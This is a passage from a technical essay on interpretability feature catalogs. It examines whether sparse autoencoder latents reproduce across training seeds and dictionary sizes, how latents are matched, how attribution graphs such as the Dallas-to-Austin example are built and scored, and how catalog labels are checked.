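The nearest neighbor of $a_3$ is $b_2$, but $b_2$ is closer to $a_2$. One-to-one assignment gives each latent a single partner and chooses the pairing with the largest total. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. Here it pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_2$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$, for a total of 2.40. Researchers then apply a threshold, most often 0.7. The first two pairs pass, but the third is at 0.48, so $a_3$ has no match.

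If each latent could take its nearest neighbor, all three would have a match. The choice of method matters much less on real dictionaries than it does here, but the threshold is a convention. A cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. However, two latents with a cosine of 0.7 can still differ considerably.

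### Changing only the random seed

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. To test how much the seed matters, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs from different seeds on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They matched latents between the two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

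Only 42% of the latents passed, and 30% did in dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even when nine dictionaries were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner, with a cosine similarity of about 0.10, responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A catalog built from the second dictionary would have no entry for the Supreme Court citation feature, and its users would not know to look for one.

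Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The second result is a concern for the catalogs because their maintainers keep adding larger dictionaries. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope suite started from the same seed. Similarities between its dictionaries for neighboring layers may therefore be partly due to the shared seed.

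Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each latent comes back. They counted a latent as reappearing if the other dictionary contained any decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they came back at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, coming back at most 5% of the time. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test is looser, as it ignores encoder directions. (Switching from nearest neighbors to one-to-one assignment made almost no difference.)

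More training reduced the unstable share, but only down to about 8%, where it leveled off at 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents mattered less to the model. Because they were active less than half as often as the stable ones, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. These results are somewhat reassuring for catalog users who care about broad concepts, but others may be looking for a rare latent.

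Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupy nearly the same region of activation space, though their individual directions differ. To show how this can happen, they built an artificial example with 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Directions for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane about equally well. The example shows that crowded features are enough to cause instability, though real models may have other causes.

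As a control, SAEs were also trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Almost none of their latents reappeared after retraining with a new seed, yet automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score well. Retraining with a new seed is therefore a useful test of whether a plausible label describes anything the model has learned.

### Splitting, absorption and canonical units

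A larger dictionary may also divide the same material into different latents. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text, so an entry for the original latent has no single successor.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether some size gives the right answer. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. (The word also appears in SAELens addresses such as `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical`, where it only marks a default choice.)

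The test for completeness inserted latents from a larger dictionary one at a time into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had supplied missing information. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which was now counted twice. The test used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. In the second smallest, with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Each larger dictionary examined this way added new latents.

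To test whether latents can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary instead of on a model's activations. This "meta-SAE" approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When they gave GPT-4o mini descriptions of such parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein latent may well contain information that its parts do not.

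The sparsity penalty can favor latents that represent combinations of features over latents that represent each feature separately. For example, if a model represents three colors and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe every combination, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can instead have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one is then active at a time, which lowers the penalty, although the nine latents describe nothing that the six could not.

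The same pressure produces absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one's job. A latent for words starting with L may be inactive on "lion" because a latent for "lion" already covers the L. David Chanin and colleagues prove in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that the training objective encourages this whenever one feature always implies another. A simplified version shows why. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with L" and $s$ the direction for "lion", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "lion" is $g + s$. Now let the specific latent take over a fraction $\delta$ of the general direction:

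$$g + s = (1 - \delta)\, g + (s + \delta g)$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. After rescaling the second direction to length 1, the two latents' activations add up to

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls from 2 with no absorption to about 1.41 with full absorption. Training therefore favors full absorption. A catalog record for the general latent would then probably show plenty of L words and give no hint that "lion" is missing.

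### The case for stable units

*Position*, by Xiangchen Song, Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues, disputes that unstable dictionaries are unavoidable. It calls on researchers to measure consistency between training runs and report it as a standard result. Its score is calculated by matching features one-to-one between runs and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs, ignoring signs. The highest score on Pythia 160M was 0.80, from a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each token and sets the rest to zero.

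That figure can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the two numbers measure different things. In the small example above, the average cosine is also 0.80, even though a third of the latents have no match. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave each method its highest consistency, and their dictionaries were half the size of Paulo and Belrose's.

For a catalog, their result on labels is more useful. They automatically labeled matched latents from two runs and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair of labels from 1 to 10. Pairs of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.58, about 83% of the total, averaged 8.28, while the most distant pairs averaged 1.71. So for most latents, a label from one run would still make sense in the next. More common latents also matched more closely, with average cosine similarity rising from 0.51 for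 the rarest to 0.96 for the most common.

Researchers disagree about which training methods are most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, who report that 81% of latents were stable in a standard SAE and 52% in a TopK SAE at about the same sparsity. But the standard SAE reconstructed activations less accurately. Part of the disagreement may come from rarely active latents, which were more common in Song and colleagues' standard SAEs and lowered their average consistency.

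Several groups have tried to improve stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was much more stable than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed activations almost as well, but the method requires training many SAEs first. In *FaithfulSAE* (2025), Seonglae Cho and colleagues proposed an approach that needs less compute. They train SAEs on text the model itself has written, because outside text may contain material unlike anything the model learned from. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho's finding that this improves stability across seeds. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) explores penalties on the SAE's weights.

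High consistency doesn't prove that the latents are the model's real units. Reusing the same seed gives perfect consistency, and a training method could also produce the same arbitrary latents in every run. Low consistency is more informative, because it shows that a latent depends on chance.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make a bolder argument. They suppose that a model does have fixed basic units, which they call atoms, and that each activation is a sum of a few of them. Under certain conditions, they prove, a dictionary of size $m$ will recover every atom that is common enough:

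$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, the sum covers all atoms except the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks and more atoms qualify. Small dictionaries would then differ from large ones mainly because they have room for fewer atoms.

They give the example of someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk from their window and might invent the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, when separate words work better. They argue that enough varied data pushes dictionaries toward the atoms in the same way.

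The tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, at a cosine of 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method of finding the main directions in data, usually gave almost no overlap.

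Their theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary, and they found cases of this. For example, the best latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries to use as many active latents as the largest. This suggests that the "blue square" problem may come from allowing too few active latents rather than from dictionary size itself.

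Peng and colleagues have shown that a common core persists in larger dictionaries, which Leask and colleagues' results might have cast doubt on. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reported a similar result for a model trained on molecules: in early layers, a larger dictionary recovered over 80% of a smaller one's latents, with cosines above 0.9. But catalog entries come from the whole dictionary, not just its core. Peng and colleagues found about 3,000 persistent directions from their 4,096-latent dictionaries, while their largest dictionaries have 131,072 latents. Nobody yet knows how many of the other latents in those largest dictionaries would persist in a still larger one. Their evidence also comes from text embeddings, while most of Neuronpedia's dictionaries describe the inner layers of models that generate text.

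### The same in what respect?

All these counts depend on how a match is defined. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare latents by their decoder directions, by when they are active, and by their effect on the model's output. They prove that the first two measures can disagree completely. For example, two latents could add the same direction, with one active on English words for data and the other on French ones. The cosine similarity of their decoder directions would be 1, but they would never be active together.

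If the rest of the model were linear, the third measure, the similarity of two latents' effects, would equal the similarity of their activity multiplied by the cosine similarity of their directions after the rest of the model had transformed them. So two latents that are never active together can't have the same effect on the same text, however close their directions are. Real models aren't linear, so for them the formula is an approximation that holds for small changes.

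Suvorikova and colleagues also show why one-to-one matching handles splitting badly. Suppose a latent splits into several parts, only one of which is active at a time. Each part's activity has a similarity of $\sqrt{m_i/m}$ to the original's, where $m_i/m$ is that part's share of the original's average squared activation. With four equal parts, each similarity is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. A threshold of 0.7 would reject all four, although together they reproduce the original's activity exactly.

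Their alternative divides each latent among several partners. It weights every latent by how strongly it is active, then uses optimal transport to find the most efficient way to move the weights of one dictionary onto the other. In two dictionaries for a tiny story-writing model, they compared two latents that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. A catalog could record that the first is nearly contained in the second, which a yes-or-no match would not show.

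In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent's contribution from a vision model, separately removed the contribution of its match from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches.

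Li found that a cheaper calculation, which needs only the activations at the layer itself, predicted almost all of these results:

$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ measures how closely the latents' activity agrees across the image, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. A pair is predicted to pass if $E$ is at most 0.25, and this prediction was wrong for no more than 1.3% of pairs in any setting. If two latents are active in exactly the same places with the same strength, but their decoder cosine is 0.7, then $E = 1 + 1 - 1.4 = 0.6$ and the pair is predicted to fail. Adjusting the strength can only lower $E$ to $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, which is still too high. The usual threshold therefore accepts many pairs that researchers can't safely swap in an experiment. Li's results are for images, so the pass rates may differ for language models, but the arithmetic is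 the same.

Two matching methods may agree on a pair of features that are not close, because the best available match can still be a poor one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction can often give the same partner even though only a small share of the pairs are close.

Researchers can't directly compare directions in different models, because the numbers in one model's activations have no fixed relation to those in another's, but they can compare what the latents respond to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a test that finds each input's ten nearest neighbors in two models and counts how many neighbors the models share. The overlap was usually higher for SAE latents than for the original embeddings, especially between models that handle different kinds of data.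 This is evidence that models share some structure, but it doesn't show which latent in one model corresponds to which in the other.

### Bookkeeping and science

Better records could solve most of the problems with names without new research. Neuronpedia and SAELens could add a file version to every address, say whether a layer number refers to a block's input or output, and keep old labels with their dates. TransformerLens could keep its table of old hook names after it removes the aliases.

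Records could also help establish whether two latents pick out the same feature. Neuronpedia's pages already have a panel for the latents with the most similar directions. The site could also store matches in other dictionaries, the measure and text sample used to find them, and the share of training runs in which a latent reappears. But someone would still have to decide which measure matters for a given claim. A researcher who uses a latent to find texts about datasets needs a match that is active on the same texts, while one who uses it for steering needs a match that has the same effect on the output.

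When mathematicians define a concept in two ways, they can prove that the definitions are equivalent, and theorems about one then carry over to the other. Nobody can do this for two latents that agree on 90% of the text, or say in advance which claims about one will hold for the other. Whether models have canonical units, and whether to use dictionaries at all, are also scientific questions. In the meantime, a measured reappearance rate would at least let readers identify entries like the unstable 10% of latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, which may describe little more than a single training run.

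## Do the catalogs record what depends on what?

If someone finds a mistake in a Mathlib definition, a program can list every theorem that depends on that definition. The nearest thing in interpretability is the attribution graph, and Neuronpedia's users had generated more than 7,000 of them by August 2025. Like Mathlib's dependency graph, an attribution graph consists of nodes and edges, but its edges have a different meaning.

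### From a prompt to a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built on the transcoder work of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda to introduce the method that other groups have since copied. Given a model and one prompt, the researcher replaces each MLP layer with a transcoder, so that the computation runs through latents instead of neurons. Anthropic uses cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A latent in a simpler, per-layer transcoder adds only to the output of its own layer.

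The result is a rough copy of the model. With ten million latents, the best copy of an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy for the prompt they are studying. At every layer and token, they add an error node that holds the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's approximation of it. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But nobody can interpret the error nodes, and they have no incoming edges, so a researcher can't trace a path back beyond one.

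The next step is to freeze the attention patterns (how much each token attends to the others) and the numbers by which the normalization steps divide, all at the values they took on this prompt. Everything between one latent and the next is then addition and multiplication by constants, so the direct effect of a source latent $s$ on a target latent $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

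Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight. Within one token, the weight is the dot product of the source's decoder direction with the target's encoder row, apart from the frozen normalization. Between tokens, the weight also includes the frozen attention. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on the word "Dallas". An attention head at the last token gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.6, and the direction the head passes on has a dot product of 0.5 with the target's encoder row. The edge is $10 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 3$.

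A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. For a prompt that called for an acronym, the default left 55 nodes and a looser setting left 236. An edge may therefore be missing only because somebody chose a stricter setting.

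### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known example traces how a model completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Anthropic first studied this prompt in its own models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on Gemma 2 2B in *circuit-tracer* and found latents for Texas, which suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

The link to their graph stores the latents they selected and the groups they sorted them into:

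| Group | Active on | Latents (layer: index) |
|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 1: 1000, 3: 13984, 4: 7671, 6: 4662, 15: 4494 |
| state | "state" | 0: 13727, 6: 4012 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4: 13154, 7: 6861, 14: 2268, 16: 25, 19: 7477, 20: 15589 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 18: 6101, 19: 1445 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 7: 691, 16: 4298, 17: 7178, 21: 5943 |

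Such a group is called a supernode. Researchers make supernodes by hand, because the right grouping depends on the question. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' acronym prompts, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The three belong together because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, but another prompt might call for separating them. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that produced all the groups they needed. Grouping nodes in the Dallas graph also involved judgment. Latent 15589 in layer 20 is active on both "Dallas" and "is", but the Texas group includes only its node at "Dallas".

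To see how the edges work, take latent 5943 at the last token. These sources are real nodes in the graph, but the numbers are invented:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas latent 7477, on "Dallas" | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Capital latent 4494, on "capital" | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Place-name latent 1445, on "is" | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Error nodes | | | −1 |

The edges add up to 7, which becomes the latent's activation if it is above the latent's threshold. If the weight from this latent to the token " Austin" is 0.4, the next edge adds $7 \times 0.4 = 2.8$ to that token's logit. If Oakland replaced Dallas, the Texas latent would probably be inactive, so the first edge would disappear and the sum would fall to 4.

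To test the Texas step, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of the Texas latents by −4 and set California latents, found with a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. (The prompt in the chart of these results is worded differently, as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in".) These results are good evidence that the latents carry information about the state, although the changes were much larger than anything the model would normally produce.

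These experiments provide less evidence about single edges. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct edge is almost certain to pass if the experimenter keeps the attention patterns frozen, because the experiment then uses the same fixed weights as the graph. A meaningful test has to check whether the effects two or more steps later match the graph's predictions.

### How much of the computation a graph covers

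Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through latents rather than error nodes. Both use the absolute values of the edge weights, rescaled so that the weights entering each node add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence $I$ is the total strength of all paths from it to the output.

The replacement score is the share of influence that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes:

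$$R = \frac{I_{\text{tokens}}}{I_{\text{tokens}} + I_{\text{errors}}}$$

The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs instead. It averages the share that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to influential nodes:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t \,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

The sum covers the latents and the output (whose influence counts as 1), and $e_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes.

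Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one Texas latent and 20% from errors. The Texas latent gets 75% of its input from the token "Dallas" and 25% from errors. The influence of "Dallas" is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$, and the influence of the errors is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$, so the replacement score is 0.6. The completeness score is $(1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75)/(1 + 0.8) \approx 0.78$. It is higher because a step that latents explain well raises it, even if the path later ends in an error node.

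For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues list these scores:

| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The large gap in replacement scores probably comes from the difference in path length. In another of their examples, the average path is 2.3 steps long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. A path that keeps 80% of its strength at each step has about 60% left after 2.3 steps, and one that keeps 78% has about 40% left after 3.7. These results are close to the reported scores.

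Pruning lowers both scores, because the removed nodes count as errors. In the acronym graph, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Neuronpedia has displayed both scores under its graphs since November 2025. It also reports that Giuseppe Birardi automated supernode creation by testing latents on related prompts, with scores of about 0.54 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness.

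Neither score depends on the labels, so swapping the labels "Texas" and "capital" in the Dallas graph would not change its scores.

### The open library and its replications

Anthropic released circuit-tracer, the open library behind Neuronpedia's graphs, in May 2025. Making a graph takes a few lines:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained(
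    model_name="google/gemma-2-2b",
    transcoder_set="gemma")

graph = attribute(model, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of")
```

The library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set covers 95% of the probability. It runs on either TransformerLens or nnsight. Hanna and colleagues list transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Llama model and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the code, `"gemma"` is an alias for the Gemma Scope transcoders. Like the dictionary names in the catalogs, it doesn't include a version.

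Researchers can also upload graphs they made with other software. Lin describes a validator that reports missing fields and formatting errors in an uploaded file. This makes the graphs compatible, but the validator can't check whether they are correct.

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review of the method, *The Circuits Research Landscape*. Several groups had written their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings, mostly on small models. Cross-layer transcoders generally gave better replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters.

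One of their experiments shows that a better imitation of the model does not always give a better graph. They trained GPT-2's transcoders further to make the copy's predictions match the original's more closely. The mismatch (KL divergence) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. In many cases, they also found too many error nodes to trace the important parts of the computation.

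Frozen attention leaves another gap. A graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to "is", but not why the model attended to "Dallas", which is sometimes the main thing a researcher wants to know. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" mostly traced that answer to a latent active on tokens following "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

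*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. The OpenMOSS team, which made Llama Scope, later built its own version, which also replaces the attention layers with sparse units. Lin and colleagues added this version to Neuronpedia in April 2026 for the model Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention unit, the graph lists the pairs of latents that did most to direct attention from one token to another, with one latent of each pair at each token. These graphs explain attention patterns, an important omission from the earlier graphs, but they depend on two sets of trained units instead of one.

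### Two kinds of dependency

In Mathlib, an edge from a theorem to a lemma means that the theorem's proof uses the lemma. This is true wherever people use the theorem. In an attribution graph, an edge from a Texas latent to a capital-city latent means that the first contributed a certain amount to the second on one prompt, with one set of transcoders. On another prompt, the amount may be different or the edge may not exist.

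Lindsey and colleagues' review compares graphs to execution traces, which are logs of what a program did in a single run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry. Graphs of addition instead show latents for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. Researchers usually discover general patterns like the helix by studying many related prompts together.

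Combining graphs is difficult because similar prompts often activate different latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. A program that merged the twelve graphs by latent number would therefore miss what they have in common, unless a person first grouped the latents that promote "during".

Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that other latents suppress when a question is about a well-known person. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher needs to know why those latents were off, but a standard graph doesn't include them.

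In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) separate the part of an edge that changes with the input, the source latent's activation, from a part that doesn't, the dot product of the two latents' directions. A catalog could store these dot products once, and they would resemble Mathlib's edges much more closely than whole edges do.

Many of these connections have no effect in practice. Millions of latents share the same residual stream, so two unrelated latents can have a large dot product by accident. Ameisen and colleagues checked a sample of connections in their research model against about 150 million tokens. Even among the top one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together.

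Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore keep only the weights that stand out statistically. They use these to predict which tokens should activate a latent, then run each token through the model to check. The predictions work for latents that respond to particular words, but they found that the connections don't always hold when the context changes. A catalog of fixed weights would be a useful list of possible dependencies, but someone would still have to test which ones the model uses.

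### The same prompt with different transcoders

Neuronpedia's "Remix" button makes a new graph from an existing one. For Gemma 2 2B, a user can keep the prompt and switch between the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope and a cross-layer set that Anthropic's research fellows trained. The two sets are separate dictionaries, so the latent numbers, labels and supernodes from the first graph don't apply to the new one.

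The structure of the graph can also change with the type of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders in their research model on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which should continue with "Denmark". The per-layer graph had a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer graph reduced them all to latents in layer 1, each of which could write to every later layer directly.

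The shorter, cross-layer graph is easier to read but may be less faithful. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforce each other through the later layers. The cross-layer graph can't show this, so if the model does work this way, that graph gets the mechanism wrong. The claim that "Copenhagen" leads to "Denmark" holds under both sets of latents, but claims about the number of steps or about reinforcement depend on which set the researcher used.

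Readers can't always tell which set of transcoders a graph uses. Hanna and colleagues write that they made the Dallas graph with a cross-layer set of 2.5 million latents, or about 96,000 for each of the model's 26 layers. But every latent in their link to the graph has an index below 16,000, which fits the Gemma Scope set, with about 16,000 latents per layer. If the latents came from the larger set, at least a few would almost certainly have higher indices, so the linked graph very probably uses Gemma Scope. The link records the pruning settings, the selected latents and the supernodes, but not the transcoders.

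### What would need rechecking after a new label?

If the linked graph uses Gemma Scope, Neuronpedia's new labeling method relabeled its latent 5943 in layer 21 as "cities" in June 2025. Someone who relied on the old label, or on the supernode's name, would want to know what else the change affects.

The graph's edges are still correct, because they are calculated without labels. Hanna and colleagues' experiment is also unaffected, because they changed the latents for Texas and California, not this one.

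The supernode needs another look because its name, "capital cities / say a capital city", is narrower than "cities". A researcher could run the prompt "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is" and see whether latent 5943 is just as active. If it is, the latent probably represents cities in general, and the explanation that the model is preparing to name a capital would have to rest on the other three latents in the group.

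After that, the researcher would have to search by hand for other work that uses the latent. Other people's graphs may include it, though Neuronpedia could find these automatically because each node has a layer and an index. Papers may also quote the old label or describe a mechanism that includes the latent, and later papers may build on those. No catalog stores these links, so the researcher would also have to search by hand if someone found a fault in a whole dictionary or a new experiment refuted an earlier claim.

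The new method relabeled ten layers of these transcoders, or about 160,000 latents, and users now see its labels when they hover over a node. The explanations in many existing graphs therefore changed, although the graphs themselves did not. When a Mathlib contributor changes a definition, Lean rechecks the proofs that use it and reports each one that fails. A new label causes no error, so an author whose argument depended on the old label might never find out. Neuronpedia now lets users download a graph together with its labels, which at least preserves what the author saw.

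### Partial remedies

A shared file format would make some of these searches possible. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that saves every result in the same kind of record. A circuit is the part of a model responsible for some behavior. Each record holds the model, the task, the algorithm that found the circuit and its settings, the level of detail, and a score for each component. If someone found a bug in one of the 13 available algorithms, a program could search the saved records and list every circuit that algorithm had produced.

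CircuitKIT can also run six checks on a circuit. Two of them use the same basic score:

$$F = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Each $y$ measures the model's behavior, such as the difference between two logits. Suppose the difference is 4 on the normal prompt and −2 on an altered one. If the circuit alone produces a difference of 2.5, then $F = 4.5/6 = 0.75$, and the circuit accounts for three quarters of the behavior. To calculate $F$, a researcher has to disable the rest of the model, and can do so in several ways. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so CircuitKIT reports results for more than one way of disabling the rest of the model.

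The other checks test whether the circuit reappears when the algorithm gets different examples, whether it persists when the prompts are reworded, whether it outperforms random circuits of the same size, and whether it also works on a related task. The first of these measures the overlap between two circuits. If each has ten components and they share eight, the overlap is $8/12 \approx 0.67$.

CircuitKIT's components are attention heads, MLP layers and individual neurons, not latents, so its records don't depend on a dictionary. But they also can't describe a graph like the Dallas one. The contents that Seth and colleagues list don't include a claim in words or the earlier results it relies on. A program could find all the circuits that a faulty algorithm produced, but not the papers that drew conclusions from them.

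Circuit-Motifs, by Michael J. Kenney, analyzes the connections in the graphs without changing them. Lin and colleagues report that it loads any graph in Neuronpedia's format and applies motif analysis, a systems biology method that counts small arrangements of nodes, such as one node affecting another both directly and through a third. The tool can compare graphs with no latents in common, and wrong labels can't affect the counts. But the counts could easily change with different transcoders. For example, seven Copenhagen latents in a row contain many small chains, which disappear when a set of cross-layer transcoders replaces the seven with latents in a single layer.

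*The Connectome of a Large Language Model* also studies networks of latents, but across a million tokens rather than for single prompts. It records which latents are active together, using transcoders with 16,384 latents per layer in two small Gemma 3 models. Two latents may be active together because both respond to the same word, so their activity together doesn't show that one affects the other.

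A weight in the model itself may be the closest thing to a fixed, Mathlib-like edge. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim have started a reference called Weightpedia for the Python model that OpenAI trained to have very few nonzero weights. They set one weight to zero, measure how much the predictions change on many samples, and try to work out when the weight matters. They consider a weight understood if someone can write a short program that correctly predicts when it matters. Such an entry would need no dictionary and would apply to every input, and other people could test the program on new code. So far they have published initial visualizations and some case studies. Most language models have far too many nonzero weights for anyone to study them one at a time.

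## How is a catalog entry checked, and what does the check show?

A label in a feature catalog starts as a hypothesis that a language model generates from a few excerpts. Researchers can test the label by having another model make predictions from it, trying it on new text, or changing the latent and watching the output. They can also test the whole dictionary or repeat a study on another model. The easiest tests to run can cover thousands of latents at once, but they provide the weakest evidence.

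### Scoring a label

The common scores measure how well a label predicts when the latent is active. A language model, called the judge, reads the label and some texts without seeing the latent's activations. In simulation, which OpenAI used for its neuron descriptions in 2023, the judge predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced methods that take less. In detection, the judge decides whether the latent is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, a program marks some of the tokens, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

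Take latent 79085, labeled "references to datasets and their usability". Here is a detection test with ten invented texts:

| Text | Activation | Does the judge expect activity? |
|---|---|---|
| "The dataset is free to download" | 10 | Yes |
| "We release our data under an open license" | 8 | Yes |
| "a benchmark of 5,000 labeled images" | 6 | Yes |
| "Survey responses are available on request" | 2 | Yes |
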